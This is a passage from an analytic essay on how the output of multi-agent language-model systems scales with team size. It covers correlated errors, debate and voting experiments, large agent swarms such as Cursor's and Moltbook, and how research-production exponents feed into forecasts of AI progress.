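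In *The Cost of Consensus*, limiting how many colleagues each agent reads did little to reduce conformity. When Bertalanič and Fortuna cut the number from nine to two, arithmetic debates used less than half as many tokens, but the share of agents giving the previous round's majority answer fell only from 73% to 69%.

### Varied answers and right answers

The gap between 1.8 and 6 on arithmetic overstates how much the teams differ in independence, because a word problem has endless possible wrong answers, and thirty agents that each gave a different one would count as thirty independent agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how strongly agents' correctness was correlated, which is the correlation that the formula for effective team size was derived for. On that measure, self-correcting teams also had a ceiling, at about 1.4 independent agents, compared with 1.1 for debating teams. These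 figures fit the small difference in accuracy much better.

The measure of variety can also make good teams look redundant, because agents that are always right always agree. Working alone, copies of Qwen3-8B reasoning at length got 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions right, and five of them in debate counted as 1.02 agents. Some of the apparent redundancy of stronger models therefore comes from agents getting the same questions right. The main result for Qwen2.5-7B does not depend on the measure of variety, since the correlation between agents' right and wrong answers also gives a ceiling of about 1.1 agents.

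For a single question, separate samples from a model are independent draws, so one unlucky draw does not make the next more likely to be wrong. Across many questions, the samples are strongly correlated because the model finds the same questions hard, as in the example with traps. The paper can therefore state that independent samples have zero correlation by construction and still fit c = 0.93 to the first-round answers on MMLU-Hard, before the agents had communicated. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer without showing whether that answer is right.

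On multiple-choice questions, much of the redundancy existed before the agents communicated, and communication added to it. Once Bertalanič and Fortuna adjusted for the difficulty of each MMLU-Hard question, the correlation among thirty agents was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after irrelevant text.

Most of these teams used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without tools or separate roles, on short questions. The formula, fitted to teams of two, three and five, predicted the effective size of teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5.5% for the main model and 12% for the worst of three model families. A small trial may therefore show when more copies will stop adding variety on the same task, but these results don't justify applying the formula to thousands of agents. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026)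 also reports that the gains from adding identical agents that vote shrink rapidly, across seven tasks and three models.

Effective team size also matters much less when agents divide the work. Thirty agents that each research a different company all contribute something, even if they would all make the same mistakes when researching the same company.

### Errors that different models share

Models from different developers, like copies of one model, can make the same mistakes, so combining them can add fewer independent votes than the number of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more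 models with the same average correlation would not raise that number above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had been independent, with the same individual error patterns, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Using models from different developers helped little, since the correlation between errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes on a second kind of test, choosing the better of two responses.

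Models' errors are correlated on other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This may get worse as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

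Agents can share a weakness even when the correlation between any two agents' errors is low. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and no two have correlated errors. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the others is, they never all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few failures, but the gap suggests that the usual formula can overstate what a large team adds.

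### Do mixed teams do better?

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that mixing models was the only change they tested that raised the ceiling for debating teams. In teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, c fell from 0.85 to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard, and the calculated ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9. On arithmetic, c fell from 0.57 to 0.35 and the ceiling rose from 1.7 to 2.9. The sizes measured at thirty agents were lower, at 1.3 on MMLU-Hard and 2.3 on arithmetic. Mixing did not remove the ceiling, since β stayed at 0.

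Adding more families would not remove it either. If a large team is split equally among G families, with correlation ρ_w within each family and ρ_b between families, its average correlation is close to

ρ_w/G + ρ_b × (1 − 1/G)

As G grows, this approaches ρ_b, the correlation between families, so the ceiling approaches 1/ρ_b. With Kohli's value of 0.39, an unlimited number of equally similar new models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

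Greater variety did not reliably improve accuracy. Thirty mixed agents got 44.5% of their MMLU-Hard questions right, while thirty Qwen agents got 57.9%. The mixed team did better on arithmetic, by 32.0% to 26.4%. These comparisons are rough because the mixed teams answered only a sample of the questions. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that mixed teams did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. The main exception was on arithmetic, where Llama and Ministral agents debating each other solved 62.0% of the problems, while debating copies of either model solved at most 39.3%. That result comes from one run on 100 problems.

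In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most debates between different models scored between the worst and best single-model debates. Mixing models did better in an older study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, where debates between GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model beat the better single-model version in three of four designs. However, the study did not compare the mixed debates with a vote among the same models.

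Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting for 80 teams of three different small models. Debate was right 88.4% of the time on average, against 89.4% for a vote over the same number of responses from the same models. Disagreement did help the debaters correct themselves. Mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies. But a team's accuracy depended on how able its members were, not on how much they differed.

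Ferreira and colleagues also tried to create variety more easily by giving copies of one model different personalities, similar to the assigned viewpoints in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. This lowered accuracy on most tasks. Three nearly identical personalities did the most damage, lowering accuracy on commonsense questions by 7.3 percentage points. Very different personalities recovered part of that loss, so the harm came from playing a role rather than from variety.

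The best evidence for mixing different models comes from models of similar ability. Chen compared votes among three different models of roughly equal accuracy with votes among three samples from the best of them. The error correlation was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the samples, which gives effective team sizes of 1.6 and 1.2. On average, the mixed vote was right 2.7 percentage points more often. When Chen formed every trio from 15 models of unequal ability, the vote on a hard test averaged 10 points below the trio's best member, because weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

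A majority vote also discards right answers that only a minority of agents give. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. Some of that 98.4% comes from lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, the share that every model got wrong rose from zero to 12.7%. Guessing matters less in Chen's mathematics problems, which had no answer options. The best of the 67 models solved 83.6% of them, and 94.8% were solved by at least one model. If a program can check each answer, as it can when it runs tests on computer code, one agent with a right answer is enough, even if many others make the same mistake.

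## How performance changes from a few agents to thousands and millions

The largest teams in those voting and debate experiments had thirty agents. By 2026, engineers were running hundreds of agents on a single program, and more than a million agents had accounts on one social network. Most reports on such large groups describe one team at one size, so they can't show how performance changes as agents are added. Measuring that change requires a sweep, in which researchers give the same task to teams of different sizes.

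### The same task with more agents

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes MacNet, a network built from copies of GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the paper appeared. An agent at each node writes or revises a piece of work, such as a program or an answer to an exam question. Each link between two nodes has a critic, another agent that reads the first agent's work and tells the next agent how to improve it. Work moves in one direction only, and agents pass on the finished version without the discussion behind it.

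The paper reports collaboration among more than a thousand agents, but nearly all of them are critics. The largest networks have 64 writers, with one critic for each link between two writers. If every writer is linked to every other, there are 2,016 links, and so 2,016 critics.

The fully linked version is an unusually direct test of the square, because every possible connection between writers is in use and has an agent working on it. Qian and colleagues averaged quality scores over exam questions, short programs, larger software projects and writing tasks. As they added nodes, the average rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. They described this with a logistic curve:

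Q(n) = δ + γ/(1 + e^(−β(log n − α)))

Here n is the number of nodes, and the four Greek letters are constants fitted to each topology. With natural logarithms, and m standing for e^α, the same curve is

Q(n) = δ + γ × n^β/(n^β + m^β)

When n is far below m, the gain over δ grows roughly as n^β, which would look like Metcalfe's law if β were 2. When n is far above m, quality approaches δ + γ and further nodes add almost nothing. A forecaster who saw only small networks could fit a steep power law and be badly wrong about large ones.

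Most of the networks levelled off at around a hundred agents, counting critics, and Qian and colleagues suggest 16 nodes as a reasonable size. They think larger networks do better because somebody is more likely to raise an unusual point. Suppose that each critic has a 1% chance of mentioning a particular flaw, independently of the others. With L critics, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.99^L:

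| Nodes | Critics in a fully linked network | Chance that a critic mentions the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6% |
| 8 | 28 | 25% |
| 16 | 120 | 70% |
| 32 | 496 | 99% |
| 64 | 2,016 | nearly 100% |

The number of comments keeps growing as the square of the number of nodes, but additional comments stop helping once the critics have found nearly every flaw they can. The same arithmetic applies to Templeton's question-and-answer communities. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so a real network would probably miss some flaws at any size.

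Part of the gain may come from length, since some of the scores favour longer work and the finished work was about 7.5 times as long with 16 nodes as with one. But when Qian and colleagues gave simpler methods the same number of model calls, majority voting improved results by only 0.9% and stopped helping at about eight agents. The critics' feedback therefore seems to have helped in a way that extra attempts did not.

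More links did not reliably improve performance. In networks of about four nodes, randomly linked agents averaged 0.652 in quality, compared with 0.632 for fully linked agents, and took about half as long. Reversing the direction of the links, which doesn't change their number, lowered quality considerably in some networks. Sending one draft to many agents worked better than asking one agent to merge many drafts.

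Adding agents eventually reduced performance in an experiment at NTT Research. Groups of 4 to 128 agents had to work out which country a hidden flag belonged to, with each agent seeing only a small piece of it. An agent that sees only green beside white, for example, might be looking at the flag of Italy, Ireland or Nigeria. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that accuracy peaked at 16 agents, flattened at 32 and declined in larger groups, while token use kept rising as agents were added.

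In one run where agents had to identify a country from its flag, 16 agents agreed on the right answer, while 64 split between two answers. The larger group saw more of the flag, so its worse result came from how it combined the evidence. More observers can add support for both the right answer and a similar wrong one, and each camp then keeps hearing from agents that agree with it.

Giving that job to one capable agent helped. The best arrangement had GPT-5.4 read reports from GPT-4o observers, and it did much worse with GPT-4o as the manager. Shaw notes that the peak at 16 agents is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. The result is good evidence that adding agents can reduce accuracy, but 16 should not be treated as a general limit.

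In a third sweep, Wu and colleagues measured how many tokens teams of 1 to 32 agents used to build eight web applications, including a library system and an online shop. Tokens per agent fell until teams had about eight members and then rose, while the total number of tokens rose throughout.

The minimum at eight means that total token use grew more slowly than the number of agents up to about eight, and faster after that. It doesn't show that eight is the best team size. If one agent uses 20,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents use 12,000 each, tokens per agent fall by 40%, but the total rises to 96,000, almost five times as many. Wu and colleagues did not measure how the quality of the applications changed with team size, so we can't tell from the sweep whether the results justified the additional tokens.

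On five applications, a multi-agent version of Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator directs specialists, completed 85.7% of the required features. Claude Code, a coding tool used as the single-agent comparison, completed 82.0%. Five applications are too few to establish a 3.7-point difference. The two used nearly the same number of tokens, but the team took about a third longer.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

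Engineers who run large teams of agents for practical work have mostly published accounts of single projects, but these accounts offer some evidence of what made adding agents useful. In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the team had no orchestrator and the agents sent one another no messages. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file into a shared folder. It then worked on its own copy of the program and merged its changes with the other agents' changes.

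After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team had produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The resulting compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for part of the start-up code on one of those processors, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those compiled by GCC.

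At first, the agents could easily work in parallel because hundreds of tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. But the kernel was a single large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files. Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files, and the team began to make progress again. Only the division of the work had changed, since there were still 16 agents and 120 possible connections.

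The locks in this project also worked much better than those at Cursor, where twenty agents had slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor's agents all had to lock one shared file to claim work. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, so they usually conflicted only when two wanted the same task. This probably explains part of the difference, though the teams also used different models and worked on different projects.

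### Up to 300 agents under one orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models to run much larger teams. The first version, released in January 2026, allowed up to 100 sub-agents, and the company raised the limit to 300 in April. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the orchestrator decides how to divide a task and creates sub-agents to do the parts. Each sub-agent keeps its own notes and reports only its main conclusions. A star with 300 sub-agents, each linked only to the orchestrator, uses 300 of the 45,150 possible connections.

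Moonshot trains the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and leaves the sub-agents unchanged. The designers had to prevent the orchestrator from handing the whole job to one sub-agent or creating pointless sub-tasks that only look like parallel work. So the reward depends on the final result, on real parallel work and on how many sub-tasks the agents finish.

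The company measures speed in critical steps, which count only the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If nine agents finish in 5 steps and a tenth needs 40, the stage counts as 40. Adding agents helps only if it shortens the longest piece of work.

Moonshot AI says that the swarm finishes tasks about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. If 300 agents were working the whole time, this speedup would imply a scaling exponent of only 0.26, and by Amdahl's law about 22% of the work would have to be sequential. The real exponent is probably higher, since many tasks need fewer than 300 agents. The company's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, reports a similar gain in internal tests, an 80% cut in running time.

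On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a single agent achieved about four-fifths of the swarm's gain by managing its context window. The agent scored 60.6% without this management and 74.9% with it, while the swarm scored 78.4%, according to the model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*. On WideSearch, which asks for long lists of items, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%.

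These comparisons did not use equal budgets, since Moonshot AI warns that swarm tasks use significantly more of a customer's credits. Its swarm page also gives quite different BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, presumably from another set-up. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats the figure of 300 as evidence of what Moonshot deploys, not as a reproducible research result.

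Running more agents at once does not guarantee a faster result either. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the largest share of its work in parallel, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time. The paper attributes time savings to dividing the task well, with little waiting and no repeated work.

### Thousands of agents on one program

Cursor used an even larger team to build a web browser from scratch. About 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 to a machine, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer in charge. An earlier design gave all agents equal status. Besides waiting for locks, those agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the whole project.

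In the final design described in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a main planner is responsible for the entire browser but writes no code. It can give part of the project to another planner, which can divide its part again. Workers pick up the resulting tasks without talking to one another or knowing about the wider project. When a worker finishes, it sends a single report to the planner that requested the work. The agents form a tree, with about one reporting link per agent.

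Over a week, the swarm made about 10 million tool calls and wrote more than a million lines of code. At its peak, it made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Lin found that requiring perfect code before every commit slowed the swarm down, because many agents could try to fix the same typing error and get in each other's way. Accepting a small, steady rate of errors worked better, as long as an agent later cleaned up a version for release.

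Lin's claim that this design scales linearly is about the number of tokens the swarm processes. Cursor did not build the same browser with 20, 200 and 2,000 agents, so we don't know how the amount of working software grew with team size. The browser was a proof of concept and, by Cursor's account, fell far short of polished software.

A later experiment gives better evidence about links, because Cursor compared two versions of the swarm on the same task. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that both had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same time limit. The following figures come from the runs in which the model Grok 4.5 did all the work:

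| Measure | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same piece of code in incompatible ways. The old swarm's agents affected one another far more often and made more commits, but they accomplished less, so neither count would have identified the better swarm. Engineers stopped the old swarm's run before the end of its second hour, while the new swarm passed 80% of the tests within four hours and later passed all of them.

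The new swarm's agents still had ways to coordinate. Planners made the main design decisions, recorded them in shared documents, and avoided giving the same decision to two parts of the team. Every agent also read a short guide that other agents wrote and updated, so they could learn from one another without direct messages.

Cursor also brought in a neutral agent to settle merge conflicts. Unlike the agent that had earlier combined everyone's work, it handled only changes that clashed, so it didn't hold up the rest.

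The new swarm also did better with other models. After four hours its scores ranged from 73% to 85%, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old swarm needed 64,305 lines of code for its database engine and the new one needed 9,908. Cursor changed the planning, the reviewing and the software for storing changes at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fewer collisions. Cursor also has a commercial interest in agent swarms.

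Costs depended heavily on which model did which job. The new swarm cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker. It cost $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and a cheaper model as the worker, and the workers accounted for only $411 of that.

Lin suspects that the swarm's advantage comes more from letting each agent concentrate on a small part of the problem than from working in parallel. A planner's context doesn't fill up with code, and a worker doesn't have to remember the whole plan. If Lin is right, dividing a large project among agents could improve the result even if they worked one at a time. It would also explain why separating agents can be more useful than connecting them.

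### More than a million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its members write posts, comment and vote, but nobody gives them a common task or requires them to read what others write. The growth laws describe a very large network whose members may contact anyone, and Moltbook comes closer to that than any of the working teams.

Even counting the platform's members is difficult. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied its records from January to March 2026. Of 1.6 million registered agents, 174,458 had posted or commented. The researchers flagged 66% of those as probable puppets, accounts that somebody runs in a coordinated way.

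| Who counts as a member | Members | Possible connections |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1,600,000 | 1.28 trillion |
| Active agents | 174,458 | 15.2 billion |
| Active agents not flagged as puppets | 59,226 | 1.75 billion |

The number of members differs by a factor of 27 between the first and last rows, or about 730 when squared. The last row is uncertain because one sign of a puppet was posting faster than a human could, which an ordinary AI agent might also do. A stricter rule flagged only 37% of active agents. But even using only the counts in the first two rows, Metcalfe's law gives values 84 times apart for the same network.

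Few of these possible connections led to an exchange. Lu and colleagues found that 93.5% of posts received no reply. The agents wrote 3.16 million comments on 2.36 million posts, so the posts that did get replies must have averaged about 20 comments each. A few very active agents appeared in many discussions, while many others rarely took part.

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the network, which by then had more than two million agents, could solve problems. They added agents that looked like ordinary members, had them post tasks, and observed how the others responded.

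The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. For an easier task, the researchers spread the facts of a school mathematics problem over several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave 40 games a year and 21 points a game. An agent has to read both comments to find the answer, 3,360. The easiest task was to continue a count by reading the last number and posting the next.

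| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult academic questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 4 posts received a correct answer |
| School mathematics with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments were correct |

On the academic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone was right 15.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 7.0% of the time. The discussions on Moltbook reached the right answer to only three questions, or 0.14%. A network with about two trillion possible connections therefore did far worse than one member could have done alone.

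Most of that gap, though, comes from questions that drew no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the discussions produced three correct answers, GPT-5.2 five and Claude seven. Those numbers are too small to show that discussion made the agents less accurate. In mathematics, 11 of the 12 comments that attempted an answer were correct, which suggests the opposite.

The comments were rarely useful to anyone else. Li and colleagues classed 76.5% of those on the academic questions as superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting problem. They then removed any direct answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models to see whether it would help. Three models did better, five did worse and one did the same, and most of the changes were only a question or two.

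Popular posts didn't produce much conversation either. The posts with the most votes across the platform drew nearly ten different agents on average, but those agents generally replied to the post and not to one another. Ten separate replies to one post use ten links, but they don't let the group correct an early mistake or combine two partial answers.

These tests are strong evidence that a large population and open channels are not enough to create collective problem-solving. They are weaker evidence about what a million agents could do with a shared goal, because Moltbook's agents had no particular reason to answer. Assigning ten of them to each question and checking their work could produce very different results with the same number of possible connections.

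### Agreement is not problem-solving

Groups of 1,000 or more language models can reach consensus. This doesn't contradict the results from Moltbook, because agreeing is much easier than finding a right answer. Drivers in a country can agree to keep left or right, and either works, but agents can all agree on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

A thousand agents could agree immediately by all copying one agent. This takes only 999 of their 499,500 possible connections, but the group then knows no more than the agent it copied, so its effective team size is one. Agreement can also hide failure, as when Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating agents were unanimously wrong. The flag experiment shows that a group that needs a single answer also fails if it stays divided.

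Lu and colleagues also measured agreement, which they acknowledge is not the same as intelligence. In one experiment, language models discussed whether to adopt a rule that they state their confidence and number their points in technical conversations. Under identical conditions, agents based on GPT-5.4 adopted the rule almost every time and agents based on GLM-5 almost never did, but neither group had solved a problem.

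The researchers argue that the shape of the network, not the ability of its members, holds Moltbook back. This is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it. They report that discussions had the same structure for all 22 models they tested, but they had decided who would take part in each discussion, so the models had little chance to change that structure. The models could affect whether they adopted the rule, and they differed enormously in whether they did.

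Their simulations have a similar weakness. In them, 100 simple agents met in pairs or larger groups and could adopt a new norm. When 5% of the agents started with the norm, 91% ended up with it if they met in pairs, but only 1.6% did if they met in threes. When 15% started with it, the norm reached about 97% of agents meeting in threes.

Lu and colleagues interpret the sudden jump as an effect of network structure. But they used different adoption rules for pairs and larger groups. In a pair, one contact with an adopter could be enough, while in a larger group an agent needed most or all of the others to have adopted the norm. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of meeting in groups from the effect of agents being harder to persuade.

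### Where hundreds of agents have been useful

Large teams of agents can still be a good use of computing. Cursor has also used its swarms to find and fix security flaws in open-source software, and to write more tests for its own code. Both jobs contain many pieces that agents can work on separately, and a program can check much of the result.

Rewriting an existing program in another language is similar, because the old version shows what each new part has to do. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000, and the new version ran to over a million lines. One agent working at their average pace would have needed nearly two years, so adding agents can help.

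The same project is just as hard to reconcile with output growing as the square of the number of agents. In that case, 64 agents would do 4,096 times the work of one, so a single agent would have needed about 123 years to write the million lines. That is 22 lines a day, which coding agents can write in a minute.

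## How forecasts of AI progress should convert numbers of agents into output

Detailed models of AI progress don't count connections. They estimate output with a research production function, a tool that economists developed to study how research drives growth. Its simplest form is

R = A × L^λ

Here R is the pace of research, L is the number of researchers working at the same time, and A covers everything else, such as their ability, speed and equipment. The parallelisation exponent, λ, is the scaling exponent for research that many workers do side by side, and is usually between 0 and 1.

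In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell explains why doubling the number of researchers need not double progress. An economy with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Growth economists such as Charles Jones call this problem "stepping on toes".

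Suppose that 5,000 experiments are worth running this month, and that each agent picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. A thousand agents will cover about 906 different experiments, 10,000 agents about 4,323, and 100,000 agents practically all 5,000. The first tenfold increase in agents multiplies the useful results by 4.8, which gives an exponent of 0.68. The second multiplies them by only 1.16, which gives an exponent of 0.06. An orchestrator could prevent duplication by assigning the experiments, but the total would still be limited to 5,000.

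### What 10,000 copies are worth

Suppose that one copy of an AI researcher would need 1,000 years to finish a programme of research. The time that 10,000 copies need depends enormously on the rule:

| Rule | Output relative to one copy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 100 | 10 years |
| λ = 0.6 | 251 | 4 years |
| λ = 0.75 | 1,000 | 1 year |
| λ = 1 | 10,000 | 5 weeks |
| One unit of output per pair | about 50 million | about 10 minutes |

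Counting pairs implies that a thousand years of research could be done in ten minutes. Trammell uses the same ten minutes in an example about a robot factory. The factory's productivity would not double in that time, however many of today's engineers joined its staff, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

Even without the pair count, using an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5 raises the estimated output tenfold at 10,000 copies, and the gap widens as copies are added. A million copies yield 1,000 times one copy's output at 0.5 and about 32,000 times at 0.75. Doubling the output takes four times as many copies at 0.5 and about 2.5 times as many at 0.75.

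### Where the estimates of λ come from

Tom Davidson and colleagues use a λ of 0.6 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), but write in a footnote that they are "not aware of good evidence" for its value. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses about 0.5 for coding work in its model. Economists' pooled estimates for human research also point to fairly strong diminishing returns. Gote and colleagues found similar exponents, 0.49 to 0.64, for open-source teams, but those teams were people writing software, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

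History gives little help because research usually gets harder as a field advances. Suppose that software improves at the rate

growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

where S is the quality of the software, a is a constant, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If the growth rate stays constant, L^λ has to grow exactly as fast as S^β. Data on steady growth therefore reveal only the ratio λ/β. Forethought starts from an estimate that the efficiency of training computer-vision models doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.36 fits that record, and so does a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.54. But the two pairs of values disagree about what would happen if a company suddenly had 10,000 times as many researchers.

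Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied" and proposes an experiment to measure them. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed helps separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a long project. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether they let more agents work usefully at once.

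### More copies, faster copies and smarter copies

Forethought's model begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but in the model it speeds up software progress only about 15 times. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies the pace by 30^(λα), where α is the weight of thinking relative to computing for experiments. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this is 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^α, or 5.5. λ doesn't apply to speed because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work.

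Other ways of arranging the same 900-fold increase give quite different results:

| What replaces one researcher | Pairs among the copies | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 404,550 | 7.7 times |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 435 | 15 times |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 0 | 30 times |

The pair count ranks these arrangements in the opposite order. It does not include speed, which is the more valuable improvement in this model.

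Smarter copies are harder to put into an equation. Forethought converts an improvement in ability into the number of additional copies that would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling the effective computing used to train a model is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and colleagues use 2, so they count one copy of a model trained with twice the effective computing as four copies of the old one. They acknowledge that this conversion is speculative, and it can't account for problems that no number of weaker researchers could solve.

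The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding and superintelligence. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments well. A median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. Better taste gets more out of the same experiments. Raising output to 3.7 times its original level by adding coders would take almost 14 times as many coders at λ = 0.5, even with unlimited computing.

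### Experiments need computing

Researchers usually have to test a new idea for training AI, and each test needs computer chips. If a company has 10,000 times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher can run only a ten-thousandth as many experiments. Both models include this bottleneck but treat it differently.

Forethought's model multiplies labour and computing, each raised to a power. With α = 0.5, progress grows as the square root of effective labour when computing is fixed. In the model, researchers can always make up for scarce chips by designing better or smaller experiments, so there is no upper limit on how much progress more labour can produce at a given moment.

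The AI Futures model is less generous. It combines effective coding labour, L^λ, with experiment computing, C, as follows:

X = (w × C^ρ + (1−w) × (L^λ)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, and w is the weight on computing. The model raises computing to the power 0.65 before it enters the formula, which gives it diminishing returns. Because the central value of ρ is negative (−0.155), the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the amount of computing sets a ceiling on X.

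Suppose that the two terms have equal weight at the start, and that labour then grows 10,000-fold while computing stays fixed:

| Treatment of computing | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing never limits research | 100 times | 1,000 times | none |
| Forethought's formula | 10 times | 32 times | none |
| AI Futures formula | 6.7 times | 13 times | 88 times |

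The bottleneck therefore makes λ matter less. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplies the result by ten in the first row but only doubles it in the last. The ceiling of 88 depends on the equal weights, which are an illustration and not the model's own setting.

### How λ affects a runaway acceleration

Once AI does the research, better software amounts to more or better researchers, who then improve the software again. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software comes faster than the last if the returns to research, r, exceed 1, where

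r = λα/β

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is twice λ, so changing λ alone can turn a forecast of steady progress into one of an explosion. At λ = 0.5, progress keeps a constant pace after the first jump from automation. At 0.6, it speeds up slightly with each doubling. At 0.75, it is 2.4 times as fast after ten doublings, ignoring any limit on how good software can get. At 2, the value a square law implies, it is about 180 times as fast.

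However, the comparison exaggerates how much we'd learn from a better estimate of λ. The historical record constrains r more directly than it constrains λ, so a higher λ would normally come with a higher β. If r stays at 1.2, Forethought's median, then after ten doublings progress is 1.3 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast at λ = 0.75.

The value of r is also very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues raised the computer-vision figure of 1.4 to about 4 to account for smarter models and improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it in three steps to 1.2, because computing power would stop growing, researchers would lose access to ever larger hardware, and the easiest improvements would run out. Using values from 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations, they find about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten, but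 say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

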